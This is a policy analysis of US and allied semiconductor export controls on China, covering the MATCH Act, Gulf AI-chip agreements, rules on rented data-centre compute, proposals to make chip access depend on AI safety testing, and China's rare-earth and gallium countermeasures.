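The ban on exporting EUV machines to China has lasted seven years. It cost the Netherlands relatively little to introduce, because ASML had no EUV business there to lose.

Restricting other chipmaking machines was harder. The United States imposed controls in October 2022, and the Dutch and Japanese governments announced theirs in March 2023. Japan's rules, which covered 23 types of equipment, took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies used the delay to stock up. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

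Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, had told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal would still let Dutch and Japanese engineers help Chinese fabs make advanced chips, which Americans could no longer do without a licence. He said neither government would restrict sales to particular companies, as the Entity List does, or specifically control exports that help China build its own chipmaking machines. Japan also decided not to apply a presumption of denial, so a Japanese licence was easier to get than an American one.

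The largest gap in the controls was in immersion DUV scanners, because the Dutch rules of 2023 covered only the best models. Chinese chipmakers bought large numbers of the older NXT:1980i, and China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

Washington for a time required American licences to export two of these older scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In September 2024 ASML told shareholders that the Dutch government would take over the licensing. Amuse on X presents this as a success for American pressure, since the Dutch had brought their rules into line. But the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that Chinese companies bought 89 NXT:1980i scanners in 2025, when each export needed a Dutch licence. If that estimate is roughly right, Dutch officials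 approved dozens of sales, and the two governments disagreed about who should get the scanner even though both had it on their control lists.

The United States was blunter with South Korea. Its December 2024 rules covered Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory even when a Korean company shipped them from Korea, though CSIS notes that South Korea might later get an exemption by adopting equivalent controls. According to ChinaTalk, the United States has not substantively changed its equipment controls since then. In April 2026, members of Congress proposed writing the same combination of threats and exemptions into law.

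### What the MATCH Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) gives officials from the Commerce and State departments 60 days to identify the machines and Chinese factories to restrict. The officials then ask every ally that makes such machines to adopt controls with the same practical effect as the American ones.

After 150 days, the officials must certify for each ally either that it has done so or that diplomacy has failed and more delay would harm national security. If diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to that country's machines. Officials can postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking verifiable steps.

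The United States claims legal authority over any foreign machine that has any American content or contains a chip made with American technology. The Commerce Department could also act indirectly, by restricting what foreign toolmakers do with American parts. For example, it could let ASML's subsidiary Cymer ship lasers from San Diego only for scanners that will not go to China.

The bill would place countrywide controls on chokepoint equipment, which in the Senate's version includes every immersion DUV scanner. It would also restrict nearly all equipment and parts bound for factories where Chinese companies make advanced chips, and for all factories belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Tom's Hardware notes that any new subsidiary of these five companies would fall under the controls automatically, whereas officials now decide on each affiliate separately.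 The countrywide controls would exempt foreign-owned fabs already operating in China, including those of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which gives South Korea and Taiwan less reason to oppose the bill.

Officials could extend the countrywide controls well beyond lithography. In the Senate's version, a machine counts as a chokepoint unless Chinese makers can meet 75% of demand in China and the other targeted countries with tools that foreign chipmakers would buy just as readily. By Bernstein's estimates, Chinese suppliers have less than a third of the Chinese market for dry etching and deposition tools, so most of those tools would probably count as chokepoints, including American ones.

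The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder version of the bill on 22 April, 36 to 8. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies more time and names fewer companies, but still covers any Chinese-owned fab in China that makes advanced chips.

| Provision | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
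| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where US restrictions already apply |
| Servicing in restricted fabs | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Any waiting period lets Chinese companies stockpile, as they did in 2023. If they kept buying NXT:1980i scanners at the estimated 2025 rate, they would receive about 37 more in 150 days, or 59 in 240 days. Castellano estimates that a large 7-nanometre fab needs 20 scanners, so 59 would equip almost three fabs. Both versions of the bill require officials who want an extension to report what they are doing to prevent stockpiling.

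In early December congressional leaders had agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill, but neither chamber had voted on the final text. Eastland reported that the act still directs the administration to impose controls on foreign companies after a period of negotiation. It also requires a licence for servicing but no longer bans it outright. If officials denied licences by default, as they would under the House text, toolmakers might notice little difference from a ban. Hindustan Times says that allies would have eight months to comply. That matches both the House's 240 days and the Senate's 150 days with the full extension, so either deadline may have survived.

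### The arguments for and against

The sponsors of the MATCH Act want to close gaps between American and allied rules and stop foreign toolmakers from winning business that American ones must refuse. *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, calls the problem the "allied gap". Senate Democrats point to loopholes for servicing and for particular Chinese companies. The Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership* reported that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wants a "level playing field" for American and allied toolmakers.

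The servicing gap is real, but the evidence that allied companies have taken over American sales is weaker. Moolenaar's committee found that the Big Five's sales to Chinese state-owned companies rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. These totals show that the controls left much trade untouched, but because three of the five companies are American, they don't show that the Dutch and Japanese companies gained at American expense.

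In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast said that China cannot make its own chips without these machines. But Chinese chipmakers already have more than 300 scanners, far more than they need for Huawei's AI processors, so the ban on new sales would mainly limit expansion. The servicing rules could affect existing production, but Congress has softened them.

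European governments object above all to Washington's claim to decide what a Dutch company may export. Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice by late June to argue against the MATCH Act, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The Dutch government considered the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, warning that the United States could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

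On 30 November the EU's trade ministers discussed the matter in Brussels. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to a POLITICO report cited in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Germany has a commercial stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that the EU would "have a response" if European companies suffered, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*, but he did not say what it would be.

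Šefčovič also said that European controls work and that nothing leaks through them. Even if true, this does not answer the American complaint, because the sponsors worry less about companies breaking Dutch rules than about the sales and services those rules permit.

Critics of the bill also accuse Washington of a double standard, IO+ reports, because it let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds while demanding that ASML give up its own sales. The defence bill would not resolve this complaint, since H200 sales would remain legal with a licence. It is reasonable to treat the two products differently, because an H200 adds to China's computing power once, while a scanner can print chips for many years and makes China less dependent on foreign ones. But that difference is not a reason for Washington to earn money from its exceptions while the Netherlands may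 not make any.

Another objection is that the bill would restrict much more than AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. Hindustan Times warns that supply would tighten if Chinese fabs could not buy new DUV scanners. The White House reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips. That is hard for immersion scanners, because the same machine can make car chips and AI processors. An exemption for ordinary chips would work only if someone could check how each fab used its scanners.

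Amuse on X argues that the act would weaken Trump as a negotiator. If the Dutch offered to immediately stop servicing the best scanners at several advanced fabs in return for continued sales to a set of older factories, a president might prefer that to a broader but slower ban. The act would let him accept the offer only if it had the same practical effect as the American controls. The House text also forbids officials to use the extension to accept weaker rules. Supporters answer that a fixed deadline makes the American threat more believable.

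A mandatory deadline helps if Washington wants full alignment and the allies are merely stalling, but it hurts if partial cooperation on a few important fabs would achieve more than a wide ban that the allies resist. The Dutch decision on EUV in 2019 came from private persuasion about a single machine, while the Dutch takeover of licensing in 2024 followed an American rule. Both methods have worked, but the rule left the Dutch free to keep approving sales.

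### Washington's power over its allies

American components give Washington its most direct power over foreign toolmakers. ASML needs Cymer's lasers, and nearly all modern machines contain some American technology. A company that ignores American rules could lose access to these parts, and its executives could face penalties. The House text would require the Commerce Department to send the heads of foreign toolmakers letters explaining those penalties.

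Access to American customers also matters, although fabs in North America buy much less equipment than fabs in China. The more important buyers are TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, which make chips for American companies. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, but losing its American parts would be worse than losing that business, because it could not finish its scanners without them.

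Carrying out that threat would also hurt the United States, because stopping ASML from building scanners would damage the industry that the controls are meant to protect. Intel designed its next process, 14A, to work with ASML's most advanced EUV machines, and TSMC cannot make Nvidia's newest chips without ASML. Fines and restrictions on individual parts are more believable threats than a complete cut-off, but they would hurt ASML less.

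The allies also rely on the United States for defence. The Netherlands belongs to NATO, Japan and South Korea have American troops on their soil, and Taiwan depends on American weapons. This must give Washington some influence, but it's hard to measure because governments rarely admit publicly to changing an export rule to please a protector. The intelligence assessment of 2019 suggests a milder form of influence, in which the Dutch acted because they came to share the American view of the danger.

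Several things limit this power. American officials cannot cancel a Dutch licence, and the EU, which runs trade policy for all its members, could use it to retaliate. China can also penalise companies that follow foreign sanctions. American industry is divided too. In October the National Association of Manufacturers and SEMI, the equipment makers' association, were among the groups that urged Senate leaders to reconsider the export measures in the defence bill. Allies may also wonder whether Washington will keep its own controls, since it reopened sales of the H20 and then approved the H200.

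It is also uncertain whether the administration would enforce the act. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, agreed to keep talking to the Europeans and stressed that the bill came from Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the administration could choose whether to implement the bill. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

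### Three governments are not one supplier

A coalition's combined market share sets an upper limit on its power. With an elasticity of substitution of 3 and 2024 market shares, a buyer's effective price for chipmaking equipment would be about 1.3 times as high if the United States alone refused to sell, 1.8 times as high if Japan joined, and about 5 times as high if the Netherlands joined too. Without the Netherlands, the coalition therefore loses most of its power, even though Dutch companies have only about a quarter of sales.

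How close the governments come to that limit depends on the machine. ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, so Dutch policy is the coalition's policy, and ASML's 100% share can count as one government's. American and Japanese companies compete in etching and deposition, so adding Japan's share to America's is justified only where Japan refuses the same customers.

Immersion DUV scanners fall between these cases. The Netherlands and Japan license almost all of the foreign supply, but the Dutch have refused licenses only for the better models and have apparently approved many of the others. The two countries' combined market share therefore shows how much they could withhold, which is more than they have withheld so far. The MATCH Act would narrow that gap by making U.S. policy binding on both, but only if the administration enforced it and the companies complied.

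## Conditions attached to chip access in other countries

The United States can set terms for chip buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia without Dutch or Japanese help, because American companies design nearly all the AI chips these buyers want. Since January 2025, it has used this position to ask buyers to invest in the United States, guard against diversion of the chips, and distance themselves from Chinese companies. None of the published terms requires developers to test whether their AI models are dangerous.

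### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, a week before it left office. The framework required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the buyer. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners that could buy the chips almost freely, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy none. All other countries got quotas, and Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates among them.

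Through 2027, each middle-group country could import chips with a combined total processing performance of 790 million, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year were exempt from this quota. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, energy and technology security.

Companies could avoid the quota by accepting conditions. A cloud company from the United States or an allied country could get a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An operator with a million chips could therefore put up to 70,000 in the UAE.

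A company from a country in the middle group could apply for authorisation to build at specified sites. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that this would let it buy more than six times its whole country's quota. The company had to meet American standards for securing its buildings, networks and staff, report to the Commerce Department, and reconsider its business with embargoed countries. Companies that didn't qualify would have to compete for what was left of the quota.

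The framework was a response to the growth of data centres outside China that served Chinese customers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

Companies were supposed to comply with the framework from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and allied governments had protested. Poland, for example, belongs to NATO and the European Union but had the same quota as countries with no American alliance.

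Nobody enforced the framework, so there is no evidence of how many countries would have accepted its terms. Its main advantage for bargaining was that buyers could read in advance what they had to do and what they would get. But it made the same offer to every country in the middle group, which was its main drawback for a president who liked to negotiate. Trump was starting a tour of the Gulf on the day of the announcement, where he offered chips through separate deals.

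Gulf countries still could not buy chips freely after the United States dropped the framework. Older rules required a licence for exports to most of the Middle East, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, risked breaking American rules. Gulf companies therefore faced legal risk if they switched to Huawei instead of waiting for Nvidia.

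### The Gulf agreements

The UAE had made concessions before Trump returned to office. In 2024 G42, its main AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as part of a deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion. This is one of the clearest cases of chip access changing a foreign company's conduct, because G42 gave up suppliers it was already using.

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. The UAE promised to match its own AI projects with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). It had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States more generally.

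The largest American concession came in July 2026. The rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies and approved companies buy AI chips without a licence. The approved companies are G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American firms, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). Other companies in the UAE must still get a licence or apply to join the list. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status.

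*U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times, says that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners. If it does, the US government will have used access to chips to change who owns the UAE's leading AI company. That would give American officials more lasting influence than a licence condition would, because they could still regulate the parent company after the chips had arrived.

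The rule lists the UAE's help in the war against Iran as one reason for the change. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles, but it had lobbied against the war and joined after Iran attacked it. The chips therefore look more like a reward for the UAE's help than its motive for joining the war.

A private investment makes the exchange harder to interpret. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser, joined a January 2025 deal to invest $500 million in a Trump family cryptocurrency company. Democrats call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much the investment, the war or the promises about security each contributed to the decision.

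| Country | What it gave or promised | What Washington allowed | Evidence of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Matching investment in American AI infrastructure, safeguards against diversion | Up to 35,000 chips in 2025, then purchases without a licence by approved buyers | Some chips in Microsoft's data centres; G42 was still waiting in January 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | A pledge to invest almost $1 trillion in the United States | Up to 35,000 chips in 2025 | Announced projects |
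| Qatar | A purchase worth tens of billions of dollars, with most chips going to American-owned data centres | 300,000 chips in November 2026 | Too recent |

The chip numbers reported in Wilkins's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* are much larger than the old quotas. If the 35,000 chips approved for the UAE are Blackwells, they equal almost 90,000 H100s, compared with the 50,000 that the Diffusion Framework would have allowed the whole country through 2027. Qatar's state-owned AI company, QAI, can buy about 100,000 chips, which would be five times the quota if they are also Blackwells.

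Approvals are much better documented than deliveries. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had computing power in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, or roughly 7,000 H100s. According to ServerNews's *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), G42 said in January 2026 that it expected its first chips within months, for the initial 200 megawatts of the Stargate UAE campus. In Saudi Arabia, state-owned Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing in October 2026. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is enough power for around 40,000 Blackwell chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) says that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer.

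American companies will also own the data centres that house up to two-thirds of Qatar's chips. This makes it easier for Washington to control who uses the chips, but the host governments also have some power, because they supply the electricity and can inspect or seize the buildings. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, points out that the UAE's help against Iran doesn't show that it can keep a data centre secure. The more American developers rely on the Gulf for compute, the more a dispute with a Gulf government could hurt them.

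### The export programme and Pax Silica

The Trump administration has also tried to increase foreign demand for American AI. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to set up an American AI exports programme. Groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips, servers, cloud services, models and applications, and the government can support those it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Buyers are expected to use American technology at every level, from chips to applications. Sellers still have to comply with export controls, including any licence requirements.

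The programme makes sense in the model of Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, where a supplier may gain future power by selling cheaply now. A ministry that runs its services on American chips and models would find it expensive to switch suppliers. But the programme's effect will be hard to measure, because Nvidia and the large cloud companies would have made many of the same sales without government help.

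Pax Silica, a group led by the US State Department, began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on secure supply chains for minerals, chips and AI. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom signed it. The Netherlands attended the founding meeting but did not sign then. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February.

Members of Pax Silica promise to cooperate and to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, by which Washington mainly means China. They get no guaranteed supply of chips in return. Singapore was a founding signatory, but the United States began requiring licences for chips going there eleven months later. The UAE did get better access after joining, but the July rule bases this on the military partnership, investment and export controls, and doesn't mention Pax Silica.

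### Data centres that serve Chinese customers

Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad without a deal like the UAE's. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 ban on exports "for an entity" headquartered in China did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

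The interim rule of 16 November 2026 closed most of this gap by requiring a licence for data centres that have large Chinese customers. If a data centre operator can't or won't say who owns and controls its customers, the Bureau presumes that the chip supplier knows of a forbidden use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for a Chinese company, so a start-up in Singapore can't simply rent the chips and pass on the results.

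Under the rule, officials will also decide on licences for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil partly by how well each government enforces its own export controls and cooperates with the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to National Law Review. Under the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American control system.

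In return, the Bureau formally repealed the Diffusion Framework, including its country groups and worldwide licence requirement. Data centres in most countries can buy American chips freely if they have no large Chinese customers. American-owned buyers in the five newly restricted countries are exempt only if their suppliers report each month what they shipped and to whom. Chinese companies can still rent chips for systems that only recommend products, videos or similar items.

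Malaysia has already moved in the direction Washington wants. Shortly before the rule appeared, its trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. This requirement could be a response to American pressure, though Malaysia has its own reasons to track their electricity use. It is too early to judge the rest, because the 90-day grace period for existing data centres runs until 17 February 2027.

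Before November, Washington had tried to limit Chinese use of foreign data centres. *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), from the news aggregator HeadTopics, says that the Bureau refused requests from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The source is weak, but if the number is right, the refusals covered more compute than Chinese companies were recorded as owning at the end of 2025.

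The Bureau now maintains that some of the renting was illegal from the start, because the 2023 rule already covered chips that a Chinese company bought through an intermediary or was the main user of. Holland & Knight reports that companies that read the rule more narrowly are advised to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. Those claims also weaken the Bureau's position in future negotiations, because foreign data centre operators have less reason to accept American conditions if officials may later reinterpret them.

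### From where AI runs to how developers build it

These conditions mostly affect where chips go, who owns them and who may use them, but two come closer to AI development itself. The Diffusion Framework required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, which developers keep to themselves, and set security rules for storing those weights abroad. The November rule removed that control, but its exception for recommendation systems shows that access to chips can depend on what a customer does with them.

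In the November rule, the Bureau lists dangers including weapons development, espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation, all of which come from what a hostile government might do with a capable model. A developer in a friendly country does not break the rule's conditions by training a model carelessly.

Researchers have proposed making safety a condition too. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue that AI chips are practical to regulate because governments can find them, count them and keep them from particular users. Large AI developers need thousands of these chips, which few companies make. By tracking and controlling chips, a government could see who is training large models, steer resources towards safer work and enforce rules. For example, cloud companies could refuse service to a developer that breaks safety rules, or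 the chips themselves could require digital approval from several parties before a very large training run. The researchers present many of these measures as ideas to investigate, some of them technically immature, and warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy and give a few governments or companies too much power.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that certifies whether a country's laws and enforcement meet agreed safety standards. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could also refuse to export AI chips to those countries. These restrictions would give each government a reason to regulate all the developers in its territory. The proposal is modelled on civil aviation, where an international body audits countries' safety oversight and other governments can keep out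 airlines from countries that fall short.

No government has adopted either version. American rules already include some of what is needed. They require licences, customer checks and reports, and officials could add a safety condition to a licence. Whether foreign developers would accept that condition depends on how much it burdens them. Testing a model before release is a far smaller burden than losing access to Nvidia's chips, so under the framework of Clayton and colleagues, the United States should have more than enough power to impose testing on a developer in the Gulf or Southeast Asia.

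Checking compliance with such a condition would be harder than imposing it. A data centre operator can list its customers, but it usually can't show whether a customer tested a model properly or reported the results honestly. Inspectors would need the developer's own records, or chips that keep a trustworthy log of what they compute.

A safety condition would also compete with Washington's other demands. The 1988 bargaining theory implies that a government that uses its advantage to get investment has less of it left for other demands. The UAE has already given money and cooperation in exchange for its chips, and once it has licence-free access, Washington can impose a new condition only by threatening to withdraw that access.

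China is a more difficult case because Beijing has turned down most of the H200s offered, but Chinese companies still want to rent better chips abroad. The Bureau will review licences for these rentals case by case, so it could ask for safety tests in exchange for compute. However, granting the licences would give Chinese developers more computing power, which the rule is meant to prevent.

### Developers in the United States

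Even a perfect safety condition on exports would miss most frontier developers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports, as well as shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. When Nvidia sells chips to Microsoft for a data centre in Texas, nothing is exported, so the Bureau of Industry and Security has no licence to attach a condition to. Identifiable American companies own about three-quarters of the world's AI compute.

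Export rules apply to American companies' data centres abroad, but on the easiest terms. The Bureau could make OpenAI's access to chips in Abu Dhabi depend on safety tests, but OpenAI could avoid the condition by training its models in the United States. Binding developers there requires domestic law. Trager and colleagues' proposal would create pressure for such a law, because the United States would need certification like every other country.

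Controls on models have the same limit, because they govern who may use a finished model but not how its developer trains and tests it in the United States. The 2026 restriction on foreign access to the models of Anthropic, an American AI developer, was a control of this kind. Such controls can affect foreign users who own no chips, and they can take effect without stopping any shipments.

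## China's countermeasures

China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and refines 91% of the rare earths used in magnets, so it can respond to foreign export controls with its own. It tightened mineral exports in 2023, 2024 and 2025, sometimes in response to chip controls and sometimes to tariffs. The United States made its clearest concession in November 2025, when it suspended the Affiliates Rule under a truce that now runs until 10 January 2027.

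### What China can withhold

| Supply | China's share of the world total | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% of primary production | Laser diodes and specialised chips; AI processors themselves are silicon |
| Germanium | Largest producer, exact share unknown | Fibre-optic glass; a gas for some types of chipmaking |
| Antimony | About 36% of mining | Mainly flame retardants, batteries and ammunition |
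| Rare earths for magnets | 60% of mining, 91% of refining, 94% of the magnets | Motors, including those in precision machines; data centres |
| 28-nanometre chips | About two-thirds of production | Cars and consumer electronics |

The 2024 rare-earth shares come from the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. China's share rises at each stage of production, so a new mine in Australia does little to reduce a magnet buyer's dependence on China if the ore still has to be refined there. Chipmaking scanners use the magnets in the powerful motors that move each wafer precisely, but no public figures show how much rare-earth material the toolmakers use.

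Gallium is mostly a by-product of refining bauxite, the ore of aluminium, according to the US Geological Survey's *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). Countries other than China have plenty of bauxite but lack working equipment to recover the gallium.

China can also refuse to buy, as it did with most of the H200s. That threat is weak against ASML because China can't replace the company's scanners. But China still accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

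### Gallium, germanium and antimony

In August 2023 China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, a few days after Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment took effect. Exporters had to name a final user, which made it hard for foreign buyers to stockpile the metals. The price of gallium inside China rose from $240 per kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025).

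In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the ban was widely seen as retaliation for the Biden administration's new controls on chips and chipmaking equipment that month.

American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11,000 to about 25,000 kilograms, although China's export ban was in force until November. Producers outside China made only about 9,000 kilograms of primary gallium that year, so the rest of the imports must have come from old stocks, recycled scrap or China itself, perhaps through other countries. The average import price rose by about 30%, to $580 per kilogram, but the increase is trivial for the United States, which uses 19,000 kilograms a year, worth $11 million at that price.

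The ban had more effect on germanium. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) estimates that American imports of the metal fell by 67% in 2025, but imports of germanium dioxide, much of it from Canada, rose. The combined germanium content of these imports fell by only a quarter. The European price of the metal averaged $4,100 per kilogram in 2025, about three times the 2023 level. China's germanium exports to the whole world had fallen by four-fifths in two years, so buyers in countries friendly to China also paid more, even though the dispute was mainly with the United States.

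The price of antimony nearly tripled between August 2024 and June 2025, then fell by a quarter by November, according to *Antimony* (Klochko, 2026). American imports of antimony oxide still rose by more than half in 2025.

These bans made the minerals more expensive but didn't cut off the United States' supply, and they didn't stop Washington from tightening its chip controls. Washington published the AI Diffusion Framework a month after the December ban and halted sales of the H20 three months after that.

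### Rare earths and the Busan truce

China's rare-earth controls caused harm much faster. In April 2025, after Trump announced worldwide tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven heavy rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply in April and May. The IEA found that some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere slowed production or briefly shut factories. Exports recovered over the following months as Chinese officials granted licences.

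The carmakers could easily have paid more. According to a 2026 IEA summary, rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, and tripling their price would add only 0.1% to the cost of the car. But a car can't leave the factory without the magnets in its motors. This is another reason the price formula of Clayton and colleagues probably understates the loss from a sudden cut-off.

On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list. Ten days later China announced much wider rare-earth controls. They added five more elements and processing equipment, and required a Chinese licence even for trade between other countries if Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1% of a product's value. ASML might therefore have needed Beijing's permission to ship a €180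 million EUV scanner from the Netherlands to Taiwan if it contained at least €180,000 worth of these materials. The licence requirement closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule.

Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) recounts. On 30 October he and Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended its October controls and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, while Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and shelved the 100% tariff.

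China kept its April 2025 licensing system and its ban on supplying American military users. These let officials slow shipments without openly breaking the truce. In November 2026, rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 escalation, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026), a repost of a news report. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had urged China that month to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately".

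### The January deadlines

The two governments have extended the truce by two months, but its parts expire on different days. The Affiliates Rule returns after 10 January 2027 unless Washington extends the suspension, and China's October 2025 controls are suspended until the same date. China's suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban runs until 27 January.

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026. Their meetings in Beijing in May and Washington in September produced a Board of Trade, a framework for $30 billion of tariff reductions, and the two-month extension, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. China's official summary did not mention the truce, rare earths, or chip controls.

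Six days later the United States announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on Chinese goods. Beijing reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than four weeks before the truce expires.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company that the Chinese group Wingtech acquired in 2019, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened in the company, citing risks to Europe's technological security. China responded by restricting exports of Nexperia's chips. According to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), about 70% of the company's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China. Carmakers around the world therefore soon had trouble getting the chips.

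The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025. The sequence of events suggests that the shortage played a part, but Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026) reported that Dutch court measures that removed Chinese managers and limited Wingtech's voting rights were still in force a year later.

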